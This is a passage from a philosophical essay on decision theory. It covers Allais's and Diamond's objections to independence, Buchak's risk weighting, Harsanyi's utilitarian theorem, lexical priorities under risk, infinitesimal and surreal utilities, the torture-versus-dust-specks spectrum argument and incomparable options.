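All three functions rank the outcomes the same way. Making each death count a million times as much would reduce the acceptable risk for $1,000 to one in four million, but no change of this sort can reduce it to zero. If the money has positive utility and a death has finite disutility, a small enough risk is worth taking. An official who refuses every such risk violates the Archimedean axiom, and so has a utility function for outcomes but none for gambles.

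### Allais's lotteries and Diamond's coin

Defenders of absolute priorities reject the Archimedean axiom, and people who think that some options are incomparable reject completeness. Independence has faced objections even from people who accept the other three axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it rests on the idea that a preference between two gambles should depend only on how they differ.

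The French economist Maurice Allais challenged this idea in 1953 with two pairs of lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a version with prizes of $1 million and $5 million, which we can describe as a draw from 100 tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
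| First choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer the safe lottery in the first choice and the risky one in the second. A common explanation is that it would be foolish to risk getting nothing when a million is certain, but someone who will probably get nothing anyway may as well try for the larger prize.

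In each choice, however, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever lottery one picks, and without them the two choices are identical. Independence therefore requires the same answer both times, and no set of utilities can produce both preferences. The first preference means that u($1m) is larger than 0.01u($0) + 0.1u($5m) + 0.89u($1m). Subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides shows that 0.11u($1m) is larger than 0.01u($0) + 0.1u($5m). Subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides of the second preference shows that 0.11u($1m) is smaller than that same sum.

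Many people also answer in Allais's way when the prizes are too small to change their lives. In one such version, the safe prize is $2,400 and the larger prize, on tickets 2–34, is $2,500. In both choices, the risky lottery is worth only $9 more on average.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a moral objection to independence. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and would benefit equally. Giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, but many people think tossing a coin is better than either, because it gives both patients a chance. Now suppose we mix each of the two original options, half and half, with giving the kidney to Ann. The first mixture simply gives it to Ann, and the second is the coin toss. Independence implies that these are equally good, so the coin toss is no better than giving the kidney to Ann. The coin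 toss also has the same expected utility as either original option, because the average of two equal numbers is that same number. No gamble can have a higher expected utility than its best outcome.

Diamond's case is harder to dismiss than Allais's. Someone who sees the algebra may conclude that the attraction of the sure million was an illusion, but the hospital does not seem to be making any mistake about probabilities. Allais's case also concerns the ranking of what is good for one person, while Diamond's concerns the ranking of what is best overall, so one could accept independence for the first ranking and reject it for the second.

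### Redescribing the outcomes

One reply to both cases is that the tables and labels leave out something people care about. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just getting nothing, because you regret the choice. John Broome and others argue that if this difference matters, the description of the outcome should include it. The first choice then contains an outcome that the second does not, so the two choices are no longer identical once tickets 12–100 are set aside, and independence permits different answers.

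An example shows how bad the regret must be. Suppose that $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.2. In the second choice, the risky lottery has the higher expected utility, 0.12 against 0.11. In the first, the safe lottery has a utility of 1, and the risky one has 1.01 (0.89 + 0.12) plus one hundredth of the utility of getting nothing with regret. The safe lottery is better only if that last utility is below −1, so the regret must lower this person's utility by more than a million dollars would raise it. Some people may feel regret this strongly, but others may give Allais's answers and honestly report that they would soon get over it.

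The same reply is more natural in the kidney case. "Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Bob gets the kidney because the doctor picked him", because the fairness is part of what happens. Few people would say this difference was invented to save the theory. If the fair outcomes each have a utility of 1.1 and the others have 1, the coin toss has an expected utility of 1.1 and is the best option.

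The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two worries about this strategy. First, if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference breaks an axiom, the axioms no longer rule anything out, so the strategy needs some limit on which differences count. Second, as Broome himself pointed out, the strategy requires preferences about impossible things. The theorem assumes a ranking of every gamble over the outcomes, including gambles that yield one outcome for certain. One such gamble makes it certain that Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss, but if the toss is fair, that result cannot be certain. Without such gambles, the calibration procedure may have nothing to compare the outcome with.

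Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson avoid some of this by using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people value propositions and there is no sharp line between outcomes and gambles. They add propositions about what would have happened otherwise. A person may find "I got nothing, and would have got a million if I had chosen differently" worse than "I got nothing, and might well have got nothing anyway". Their theory can accommodate both Allais's preferences and Diamond's. In later work they also let people value chances themselves, so that a 1% chance of getting nothing may matter more on its own than when it is added to a large one.

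### Weighting risk

Lara Buchak keeps the original outcomes but changes the rule for combining them. Part of the motivation comes from cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which two coffee drinkers both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys a second cup as much as the first but is reluctant to give up a guaranteed cup for a chance of more. Under expected utility theory, the second cup must add less utility than the first for both drinkers, although this is true only of the one who cannot tolerate it.

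Buchak's formula starts with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome, since the person is guaranteed at least that much. It then adds each step up in utility to a better outcome, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) equals p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility, by the same breakdown into steps we used for A, B and C. If r(p) is p², a person gives less weight to improvements that depend on luck. For the second coffee drinker, the coin toss is then worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 cups, less than the guaranteed cup.

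This weighting also fits Allais's preferences. Suppose the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. In the first choice, the risky lottery gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, risky | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
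| Second choice, safe | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Second choice, risky | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The risky lottery has the higher expected utility in both choices. Its risk-weighted value is lower than the safer option's in the first choice but higher in the second, and this calculation doesn't involve regret.

Buchak's formula does not help with the kidney case, however. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to get the kidney, the difference between the two outcomes is zero whatever weight we give it, so the coin toss is still no better than giving the kidney to Ann. Someone who shares Allais's attitude to risk and Diamond's view of fairness would have to both weight risk and redescribe the outcomes.

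People who violate independence can also have reason to avoid free information. Suppose someone with Allais's preferences can find out, before making the second choice, whether the winning ticket is among 12–100. If it is, both lotteries pay nothing. If it isn't, they must choose between a certain million and a 10 in 11 chance of five million. Someone who would then take the certain million will in effect end up with the safe lottery, which they now consider worse than the risky one, so they would prefer not to be told. Someone who would instead take the gamble has the same reason to avoid the information before the first choice, where it would lead them to give up the safe lottery. Critics of Buchak take this as a sign of irrationality. It is awkward, but a person who cares about the overall spread of prospects can reply that finding out changes that spread.

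### Do the numbers measure how good outcomes are?

A utility of 0.7 for partial recovery doesn't tell us that it is 70% as great an improvement as full recovery, because the patient's choices show only which risks the patient would take. John Harsanyi nevertheless thought that these utilities could be used to defend utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total of everyone's well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his argument as a theorem about two kinds of ranking. One ranks gambles by how good they are for a particular person, and the other by how good they are overall. Harsanyi assumed that both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. He also assumed the Pareto principle, applied to gambles and individuals, including the condition that two gambles equally good for everyone are equally good overall. It follows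 that the overall ranking orders gambles by a sum of the individuals' utilities, suitably scaled.

Two people, Ann and Bob, are enough to show why. We can choose the scales so that some outcome has a utility of 0 for Ann, for Bob and overall. Suppose that an outcome with a utility of 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob has an overall utility of a, and that one with 0 for Ann and 1 for Bob has an overall utility of b. A coin toss between these outcomes has an overall expected utility of (a + b)/2 and an expected utility of ½ for each person. By the Pareto principle, an outcome that gives each of them ½ for certain is equally good overall, so its overall utility is also (a + b)/2. The same reasoning with other probabilities gives an overall utility of a × Ann's utility + b × Bob's utility, and we can remove a and b by changing the units of Ann's and Bob's scales.

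Someone who cares about equality may object, because the coin toss always leaves one person worse off than the other and the sure outcome does not. Harsanyi had a second argument, in which an impartial observer ranks societies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in them. He argued that an observer who satisfies the axioms will again rank societies by the sum of utilities. John Rawls later used a similar device but concluded that people in such a position would choose the society in which the worst-off do best.

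Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned the last step of Harsanyi's argument, from a sum of utilities to a sum of well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ann's well-being is 100 and Bob's is 0, their total well-being is 100 and their utilities add up to 10. If both have a well-being of 36, their total well-being is only 72, but their utilities add up to 12. Harsanyi's formula ranks the second outcome higher, while a utilitarian prefers the first. The formula then expresses prioritarianism, a rival view on which benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. We can't tell which of the two views the theorem supports unless we know how utility is related to well-being.

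Harsanyi never really answered this. Sen wrote that when discussing welfare "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only", meaning von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Harsanyi replied that using these utilities to choose policies while declining to call them welfare would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves suggests that each relied on a different view of what makes a quantity meaningful. Harsanyi may have thought that a meaningful quantity must have a procedure for measuring it, as utilities do. Sen thought that we could learn about the size of welfare gains through introspection, whether or not it showed up in anyone's choices.

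Greaves rejects both views. We cannot define mass and force by separate measuring procedures, so Harsanyi's standard would rule out good science. But introspection cannot give a word a meaning it lacks, and she thinks "well-being" was probably indeterminate before decision theory existed. She compares the problem to asking whether a parcel twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, people could agree about which lives are better without having settled what makes one gain in well-being twice as large as another. Harsanyi was then entitled to settle it by adopting the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, just as a physicist may specify which of two quantities "mass" refers to.

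She also asks what other scale Sen and Weymark could have had in mind. If well-being is happiness, one might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or measure whatever in the brain produces happiness, such as a hormone. But there is no particular reason to think that each extra level or unit matters equally. The von Neumann-Morgenstern scale at least comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for which gains. Greaves finds it more plausible that "well-being" refers to this scale, or is indeterminate, than that it refers to some other scale, but she describes her case as preliminary. She accepts a separate criticism, that Ann's and Bob's utilities are no easier to compare than those of the two travellers, so the theorem supports at most a weighted sum.

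Her argument is a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi confused two well-understood quantities, since nobody has clearly specified the second one. But it gives utilitarians less than Harsanyi promised. If "well-being" was indeterminate, the theorem shows that utilitarianism is true on one precise meaning of the word, but supports prioritarianism on another. The choice between them also depends on whether expected utility is the right response to risk. If a patient follows Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² and is indifferent between partial recovery and a 70% chance of full recovery, they value partial recovery at 0.7², or 0.49. This patient violates independence, so Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to them. Anyone who thinks the patient is reasonable has a reason to doubt that 0.7 ever measured how good partial recovery is.

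## Values that no amount of another value can outweigh

On the usual reading, which some scholars dispute, John Stuart Mill thought that people who have known both intellectual and bodily pleasures would not give up the first kind for any quantity of the second. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) collects several views with the same structure. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music, and Cardinal Newman thought a single venial sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Absolute prohibitions belong here too. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to punish someone for a crime you know they did not commit, and that it is a mistake even to ask how many happier citizens would justify it.

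A commenter in an online debate about utility gives a more everyday example. The commenter would rather chickens survived than died out, and would rather their grandmother lived than died. But they would accept any probability of any number of chickens dying rather than any probability of their grandmother dying.

All of these people give one value lexical priority over another. The commenter goes further than Mill by extending that priority to every probability, however small. You can think that no number of headaches is as bad as a death without thinking that no number is as bad as a one-in-a-billion chance of a death. Expected utility theory can accommodate the first belief with ordinary real numbers, but not the second.

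### Headaches that count for less and less

Suppose that one person's headache has a disutility of 1/2, a second person's headache adds 1/4, a third adds 1/8, and so on. The total approaches 1 but never reaches it. If a death has a disutility of one million, no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Someone who ranks gambles by expected utility using these numbers satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They will treat a risk of death above one in a million as worse than any number of headaches, and a smaller risk as less bad than some number of them.

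Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, objects that this strategy places a different value on the wellbeing of different people. The twentieth person's headache counts for about a millionth, although it hurts as much as the first. A slower decline would be less extreme, but the total can stay below a fixed limit only if later headaches eventually count for almost nothing. Most people who put lives before headaches think instead that every headache matters equally and that headaches are the wrong sort of thing to add up to a death. But if each headache adds the same amount, enough of them will exceed any finite disutility we give to the death.

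### Priority over every chance

The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 can represent the commenter's ranking of the four outcomes, in which the grandmother lives or dies and the chickens survive or die out. But suppose the commenter also ranks gambles on these outcomes, preferring the one with the lower probability that the grandmother dies and breaking ties by the higher probability that the chickens survive. Two real numbers then describe each gamble, and the first has lexical priority over the second. This is Debreu's lexical plane again, with probabilities in place of years and dollars, so no utility function can represent the commenter's preferences over gambles.

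The same is true of the official who puts deaths before money. No real-valued formula, including averaging, can put the official's gambles in the right order.

### Infinite utilities, vectors and infinitesimals

Giving a death infinite disutility, the obvious remedy, makes every chance of a death equally bad, however small. Alan Hájek made a similar point about Pascal's wager, the argument that one should try to believe in God because heaven is infinitely good. If heaven has infinite utility, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also has infinite expected utility, because half of infinity is infinity. So does any other action with some chance of ending in belief.

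In Martin Smith's example, a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can choose among three drugs that all cure the disease but sometimes cause a fatal reaction. The third is plainly the best choice, yet if a fatal reaction has infinite disutility, all three are equally bad.

| Drug | Chance of a fatal reaction | Expected utility if death is minus infinity | Expected utility as a vector (deaths, headaches) |
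|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second | 1% | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Third | 0.000001% | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |

The last column uses a method that Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954. Each outcome gets a vector, a list of numbers with the most important value first. A death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). To evaluate a gamble, we average each position in the list separately, then compare the results in dictionary order. The third drug comes out best because its first number is the highest. Having any number of headaches for certain also ranks above all three drugs.

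Dropping the Archimedean axiom from expected utility theory leaves exactly these vectors. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that a complete and transitive ranking of gambles satisfies independence if and only if such vectors, which may be infinitely long, represent it. We find the positions in the vector by comparing differences between outcomes. The difference between life and death belongs in an earlier position than the difference between having a headache and not having one if any chance of the first, however small, outweighs an almost certain chance of the second. If some chance of one can make up for some chance of the other, they belong in the same position. If the ranking also satisfies the Archimedean axiom, one position is enough, and the vectors are ordinary real-valued utilities.

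Many people doubt the Archimedean axiom. McCarthy and colleagues cite a familiar case in which someone prefers their comfortable life to any gamble between gaining an extra dollar and being tortured to death. That preference seems at least permissible, and dropping the axiom allows it without changing the rest of the theory. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies the same idea to environmental policy, to give catastrophes such as severe climate change priority over ordinary costs.

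The drawback is that the numbers in the second position mean less than they seem to. Suppose an official's vector is (−deaths, dollars). We could replace the second entry with dollars minus a thousand times the number of deaths, and the vectors would still represent the same ranking. The second entry matters only when two gambles have the same expected deaths, and then we subtract the same amount from both. So we can't use the second entries to compare the financial value of two outcomes with different numbers of deaths. The official would also agree that there is no rate of exchange between lives and money.

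*The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) shows that lexically ordered vectors can represent any ordering, whatever the options are. So anyone with a ranking has a utility function, if its values can be vectors. This claim is much weaker than the one people usually make, because the vectors may need infinitely many entries and can't be added up across people to get a single total.

Someone who would rather have a single number can use infinitesimals. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. No real number is infinitesimal, but mathematicians can extend the real numbers to a larger system that contains infinitesimals. One way is to list every true statement about the real numbers in a suitable formal language, then add the requirements that some number c is larger than 1, larger than 2, and so on through all the real numbers. The real numbers can satisfy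 any finite part of this list, so, by a standard theorem of logic, some number system satisfies all of it. In that system, 1/c is an infinitesimal.

Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, gives the lexical plane a simple utility function. The pair (r, s) gets the utility r + εs, where ε is an infinitesimal. However large s is, εs stays smaller than any difference in r, so it matters only when the values of r are equal. Ordinary algebra still works, and we can average these utilities in the usual way for gambles with finitely many outcomes. But the person's preferences don't determine which infinitesimal to use. If ε works, so do 5ε and ε². The ratio between the weight of a life and the weight of a dollar is therefore an artefact of our choice of ε.

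Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio use the surreal numbers, which John Conway invented in the 1970s. These include the real numbers, an infinite number ω, and the results of arithmetic with it, such as ω − 1, ω/2 and 1/ω. Since ω/2 is smaller than ω, a half chance of heaven is worse than heaven for certain, and the coin-tosser in Pascal's wager no longer does as well as the believer. If a death has a utility of −ω, the three drugs have expected utilities of −0.2ω, −0.01ω and −0.00000001ω, and the doctor can choose the third.

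Chen and Rubio also allow probabilities to be infinitesimal. If a death has a disutility of ω and a headache has a disutility of 1, a 1/ω probability of death is exactly as bad as a headache. This restores something like the Archimedean axiom, although no risk of death with a real-valued probability is small enough to balance a headache. As with Rizza's approach, one still has to decide whether the utility of a death is −ω, −2ω or −ω². Gambles with infinitely many outcomes also raise technical difficulties, because limits of surreal numbers don't behave like limits of real numbers.

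These systems can represent absolute priorities, which answers the complaint that mathematics has no room for them. They can faithfully represent the grandmother's priority over the chickens. Many people find the advice that follows from that priority unacceptable, and the systems can represent that advice too.

### The lesser value never gets a turn

Suppose a friend has a headache and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. The drive has perhaps a one in a hundred million chance of killing someone. If preventing deaths takes priority over curing headaches however small the risk of death, you should stay at home, even if the drive would cure a billion headaches. The headaches would affect the decision only if driving and staying at home carried exactly the same risk of death, which is almost never true of two acts.

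The commenter with the grandmother faced the same objection. Chickens can spread influenza, so their survival makes some difference to the grandmother's chances, and the commenter's concern for chickens will therefore never affect a decision. A utility function that assigns 1 if the grandmother is alive and 0 if she is dead, and ignores chickens, would predict all of the commenter's decisions. The commenter answered that grandmothers eventually die, after which the chickens would matter. But nobody can be completely certain that the grandmother is beyond saving, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance of bringing her back would take priority over every chicken alive.

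Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise this problem for absolute prohibitions in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their main example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill several people, and the only way to prevent it is to shoot the skier. We don't know whether the skier means to kill them. If killing people who are not deliberately threatening anyone is absolutely prohibited, how likely must it be that the skier is innocent before the prohibition applies?

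Huemer extends the problem to every view with a lexical priority and sets out the possible answers. One is that the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of breaking it. Kant held that you must always keep your promises, and there is always some chance that you have forgotten one, so nearly everything you do would be wrong. The opposite answer is that the prohibition applies only when you are certain of breaking it, which makes it useless because people are almost never certain of anything. The natural compromise is to apply the prohibition only to risks above a limit, such as 1%.

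The limit fails when acts combine. Suppose two skiers on separate slopes are each about to start an avalanche, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being innocent. Both risks are below 1%, so you may shoot either skier, whether or not you shoot the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.992², or 1.59%, so you may not shoot both. The reverse happens with goods that we have a duty to promote. Suppose that any chance above 1% of a great work of art takes priority over relieving poverty, and that two artists each have an independent 0.8% chance of producing one if you support them. Each grant on its own is a mistake, but making both is required.

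This result is worse than awkward, because no ordering could produce it. You can shoot both skiers, only the first, only the second, or neither. Suppose you ranked all four options and chose the best. If shooting the first skier is at least as good as not shooting him, whatever you do about the second, and the same is true of shooting the second, whatever you do about the first, then by transitivity shooting both is at least as good as each of the alternatives. So someone who applies the 1% limit to each shot and also to the pair can't be choosing from a single ranking, whether its utilities are real numbers, vectors or surreal numbers.

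### Repairs to the limit

One could instead apply the limit only to the combined risk of everything a person does, not to each act separately. If you have shot the first skier, you must then spare the second. Huemer replies that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose the limit is 1% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. After about a thousand convictions, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person exceeds 1%, and after a million it is over 99.99%. If we count each juror's risks separately, the standard of proof depends on which other trials the jurors have sat on, and two jurors hearing the same evidence may have to vote differently.

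Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed a better repair, in which each skier is entitled to object only to the risk to himself. That risk is 0.8% however many other skiers you shoot. The limit then applies to the risk each person bears, not to the chance that at least one of them is innocent. This fits criminal justice well, because a large court system is almost certain to punish some innocent people, but each innocent person may run only a small risk of being punished.

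Huemer objects that two acts may still endanger the same person and, more seriously, that a limit on individual risk can favour killing a million civilians for certain over a 10.1% chance of killing one. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways, both of which would save many more lives than they cost. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, along with a million civilians. Shooting the brother exceeds the limit, but destroying a city does not, because each civilian in the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed. Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem, because the computer could choose among more cities.

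Other absolutists forbid only intentional harm to innocent people, because we can be certain of our own intentions. But you may intend to harm someone without knowing whether they are innocent, and you still need to decide how sure you must be that they are not. Forbidding the harm only if you intend to harm the person *as* an innocent doesn't solve the problem. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender could then say that he would have been just as pleased if everyone in it had been a soldier.

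Limits also seem arbitrary, because it is hard to say why a 1% risk should be acceptable and a 1.1% risk forbidden. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a limit instead of choosing one. Suppose you have a ticket to a game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is infinitely good and breaking one is infinitely bad, while the game is worth 20 and painting without having promised is worth 5. If the chance that you promised is p, painting has a chance p of reaching any level of value above 5 and up to 20, and the game has a chance of 1 − p. Painting is more likely than the game to reach any other level. So once p is at least one half, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level, and more likely to reach some. It is hard to see what reason you could then have for going to the game.

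The limit of one half has the advantage of not depending on the values 20 and 5, but it requires treating a kept promise as infinitely good. If keeping a promise only avoids a wrong and is worth 5, like any other afternoon of painting, painting has no chance of reaching 20, and the argument works only when you are certain that you promised. One half is also a very high limit for a criminal court. Tarsney describes his answer to the problem of combined acts as intuitively imperfect.

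Martin Smith, building on work by Chad Lee-Stronach, instead ignores sufficiently unlikely outcomes before calculating anything, as Lee-Stronach does. If we ignore chances below two in a hundred million, the drive to the pharmacy has no relevant risk of death, and the friend's headache counts after all. But it is hard to decide what to count as one outcome. Suppose you could give your friend a pill from a pile of a hundred million, ten of which are poisoned and the rest of which cure headaches. The chance of poisoning your friend is one in ten million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is one in a hundred million, so if we count each pill as a separate outcome, we may ignore all ten. We may also ignore each harmless pill for the same reason, which leaves no outcomes to consider.

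Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal rather than those that are improbable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need one, such as brake failure or somebody running into the road. Picking a poisoned pill at random wouldn't, however many pills there are. Dividing an outcome into smaller ones doesn't make them more abnormal, so the calculation no longer depends on how we list the outcomes.

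This works mathematically, but I doubt that abnormality can settle which risks are acceptable. If only one pill in the hundred million is poisoned, the pill is exactly as likely to kill your friend as the drive is to kill someone, yet Smith's account lets you ignore the crash but not the poison. His rules also imply that a fatal crash on at least one of many drives is no less abnormal than a fatal crash on the one drive where it would be least abnormal. With a hundred million drives, the chance of at least one death is about 63%, yet a transport ministry that ignored abnormal outcomes could leave the deaths out of its plans.

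Huemer concludes that we should give up lexical priority. If the weight against punishing an innocent person for certain is some finite W, the weight against a chance p of doing so is p × W. The weight then grows in proportion to the risk, and W can be as large as one likes. This is the simplest solution, and his objections to a limit on risk are strong. But they do not rule out the belief that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. The declining disutilities at the start of this section are consistent with that belief, and they never permit two acts separately while forbidding them together. Their disadvantage is that whether curing a million people's headaches is worth a small risk of death depends on how many *other* people have headaches.

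### From torture to dust specks

The spectrum argument against lexical priority does not involve risk. Its best-known example comes from a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Most people at first answer that the torture is worse, however many specks there are. The spectrum argument against this answer has three premises.

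1. There is a series of harms that starts with fifty years of torture and ends with a dust speck, in which each harm is only slightly milder than the one before.
2. For any number of people who suffer one harm in the series, it would be worse if some much larger number suffered the next.
3. "Worse than" is transitive.

One person being tortured for fifty years is less bad than a thousand people each being tortured slightly less severely for forty-nine years. That is less bad than a million people suffering something milder still. If the series has a thousand steps and the number of victims grows a thousandfold at each, it ends with 10^3000 people who have dust in their eyes, which is worse than one person's torture. Yudkowsky's number was far larger, a tower of powers of three more than seven trillion levels high.

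Yudkowsky accepted the conclusion and chose the torture. Alastair Norcross had earlier defended a similar trade between lives and headaches, partly by arguing that we already accept it when we drive. His argument has some force. Suppose a hundred million people each drive to the pharmacy for a friend, and each drive is right whether or not the others take place. Then all the drives together are right too, by the principle that Huemer uses against limits on risk. They can be expected to kill one person and cure a hundred million headaches. Someone who accepts this may still refuse to kill a particular person to cure the same headaches, because that person would face certain death, while nobody on the roads faced more than a tiny risk. The drives show that we trade *risks* of death for headaches, but Norcross needs to show that we should also trade a certain death for them.

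Those who reject the conclusion can deny the second premise. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz worked out what this commits them to. Suppose harms form an ordering and no number of specks is as bad as one person's torture. Then the series must contain two neighbouring harms such that some number of people suffering the first is worse than *any* number suffering the second. Otherwise we could replace the torture with enough of the next harm, replace that with enough of the one after, and eventually reach a number of specks at least as bad as the torture.

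Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also showed that a break of this kind can be less drastic than it sounds. It seems incredible because a tiny difference in severity would appear to matter so much that numbers stopped counting. Suppose, however, that each harm has a limit, 1,000 for the torture, 999 for the next harm, and so on down to 10 for a speck, and that n people suffering a harm have a total disutility of n/(n + 1) times its limit.

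| People affected | Torture (limit 1,000) | Next harm (limit 999) | Dust speck (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 499.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 666.7 | 666 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 999.001 | 998.002 | 9.99 |
| Any number | below 1,000 | below 999 | below 10 |

One person's torture is worse than any number of specks. Yet at every step of the series, it is worse for two people to suffer the milder harm than for one person to suffer the more severe one. The second premise fails only for large numbers of people. A thousand people suffering the torture have a total disutility of just over 999, and no number of people suffering the next harm can reach that total. The two harms are almost equally bad for each victim, and no single pair of neighbouring harms accounts for the huge difference between the ends of the series.

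However, the example has the unappealing implication that adding a dust speck can be far worse than torturing another person. If a million people are already suffering the torture, one more victim adds about a billionth to the total, while the first dust speck adds 5. We could avoid this by requiring separability, the principle that people whose lives are the same in two outcomes don't affect which outcome is worse. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that, given modest further assumptions, separability is incompatible with the view that some quantity of one good is better than any quantity of another.

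Separability makes the break worse. If a thousand cases of one harm are worse than any number of cases of the next, then a single case of the first must also be worse than any number of the second. Suppose instead that a single case of the first is no worse than, say, fifty of the second. By separability, we can replace the thousand cases one at a time, each with fifty milder ones, and no replacement makes things better. The resulting fifty thousand milder cases are at least as bad as the original thousand, which contradicts the assumption. The vectors from earlier in this section have this sort of break where a harm moves from the first position to the second.

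A defender of lexical priority therefore has to either let the importance of one person's suffering depend on how many others suffer, or believe that somewhere in the series one person's harm is worse than a slightly milder harm to any number of people. I find the second option easier to believe, particularly if pain at some point becomes so severe that the victim can no longer think or care about anything else. The transition is probably gradual, and nobody could say exactly where it happens. But the second premise makes a claim about every step, so we should be less confident in it than in any single step. If we were 99.9% sure of each of a thousand steps and treated them as independent, we would be only 37% sure of them all.

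The proof assumes that harms form an ordering, so another way to escape it is to leave some neighbouring harms unranked. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject a different part of that assumption. They think that each step makes things worse but that the specks are still less bad than the torture, so "worse than" is not transitive. If they are right, richer numbers won't help, because vectors, infinitesimals and surreal numbers are all transitively ordered too.

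## Options that cannot be ranked against each other

Any two real numbers are either equal or ordered, and so are any two lexically ordered vectors or surreal numbers, so none of these systems can represent two options as unranked. The best-known argument that such options exist compares careers. Someone choosing between becoming a clarinettist and a lawyer might judge, after careful thought, that neither career is better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better clarinet career, paying $10 a year more, would be better than law, yet few people would conclude that it is.

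Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject this argument, but they set it out clearly. It has three premises.

1. The clarinet career is not better than the law career, and the law career is not better than the clarinet career.
2. The clarinet career with the $10 raise is better than the clarinet career without it.
3. The clarinet career with the raise is not better than the law career.

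Suppose the two original careers were equally good. The clarinet career with the raise is better than the one without it, so by transitivity it would also be better than law. This contradicts the third premise, so the original careers are not equally good. By the first premise, neither is better than the other, so they are incomparable. Ronald de Sousa introduced this small-improvement argument in 1974 as an objection to the completeness axiom. Joseph Raz applied it in the 1980s to what is good, rather than what someone prefers, and Ruth Chang adapted Raz's version into the choice between music and law.

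A small improvement also made no difference to the coffee drinker who could not taste a single grain of sugar. Giving each option a margin as well as a number works in many cases like that one, but not for the careers. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes the full pattern. You prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, but you have no preference between A and B, between A and B+, or between A+ and B. With margins, the number for A+ must be above the top of A's margin, because you prefer A+ to A. The number for B+ can't be above the top of A's margin, because you don't prefer B+ to A. A+ therefore has a higher number than B+. But the same reasoning with the letters exchanged gives B+ a higher number than A+, which is a contradiction. The person choosing a career can tell that an extra $10 is an improvement, but it doesn't help them compare music with law.

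### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability or parity

One explanation is that there is a true ranking but the person doesn't know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls gaps of this kind uniquely resolvable, meaning that there is exactly one way to fill them, and traces them to a lack of knowledge or reflection. The first premise is then unjustified. If you can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier, you can't conclude that neither is, and adding a coin to one won't settle the question. However, many people would still be unable to rank the careers after reading a complete description of both lives, and it is hard to say what else they would need to learn. Perhaps they would be like someone who has all the information needed to solve a mathematical problem but hasn't solved it.

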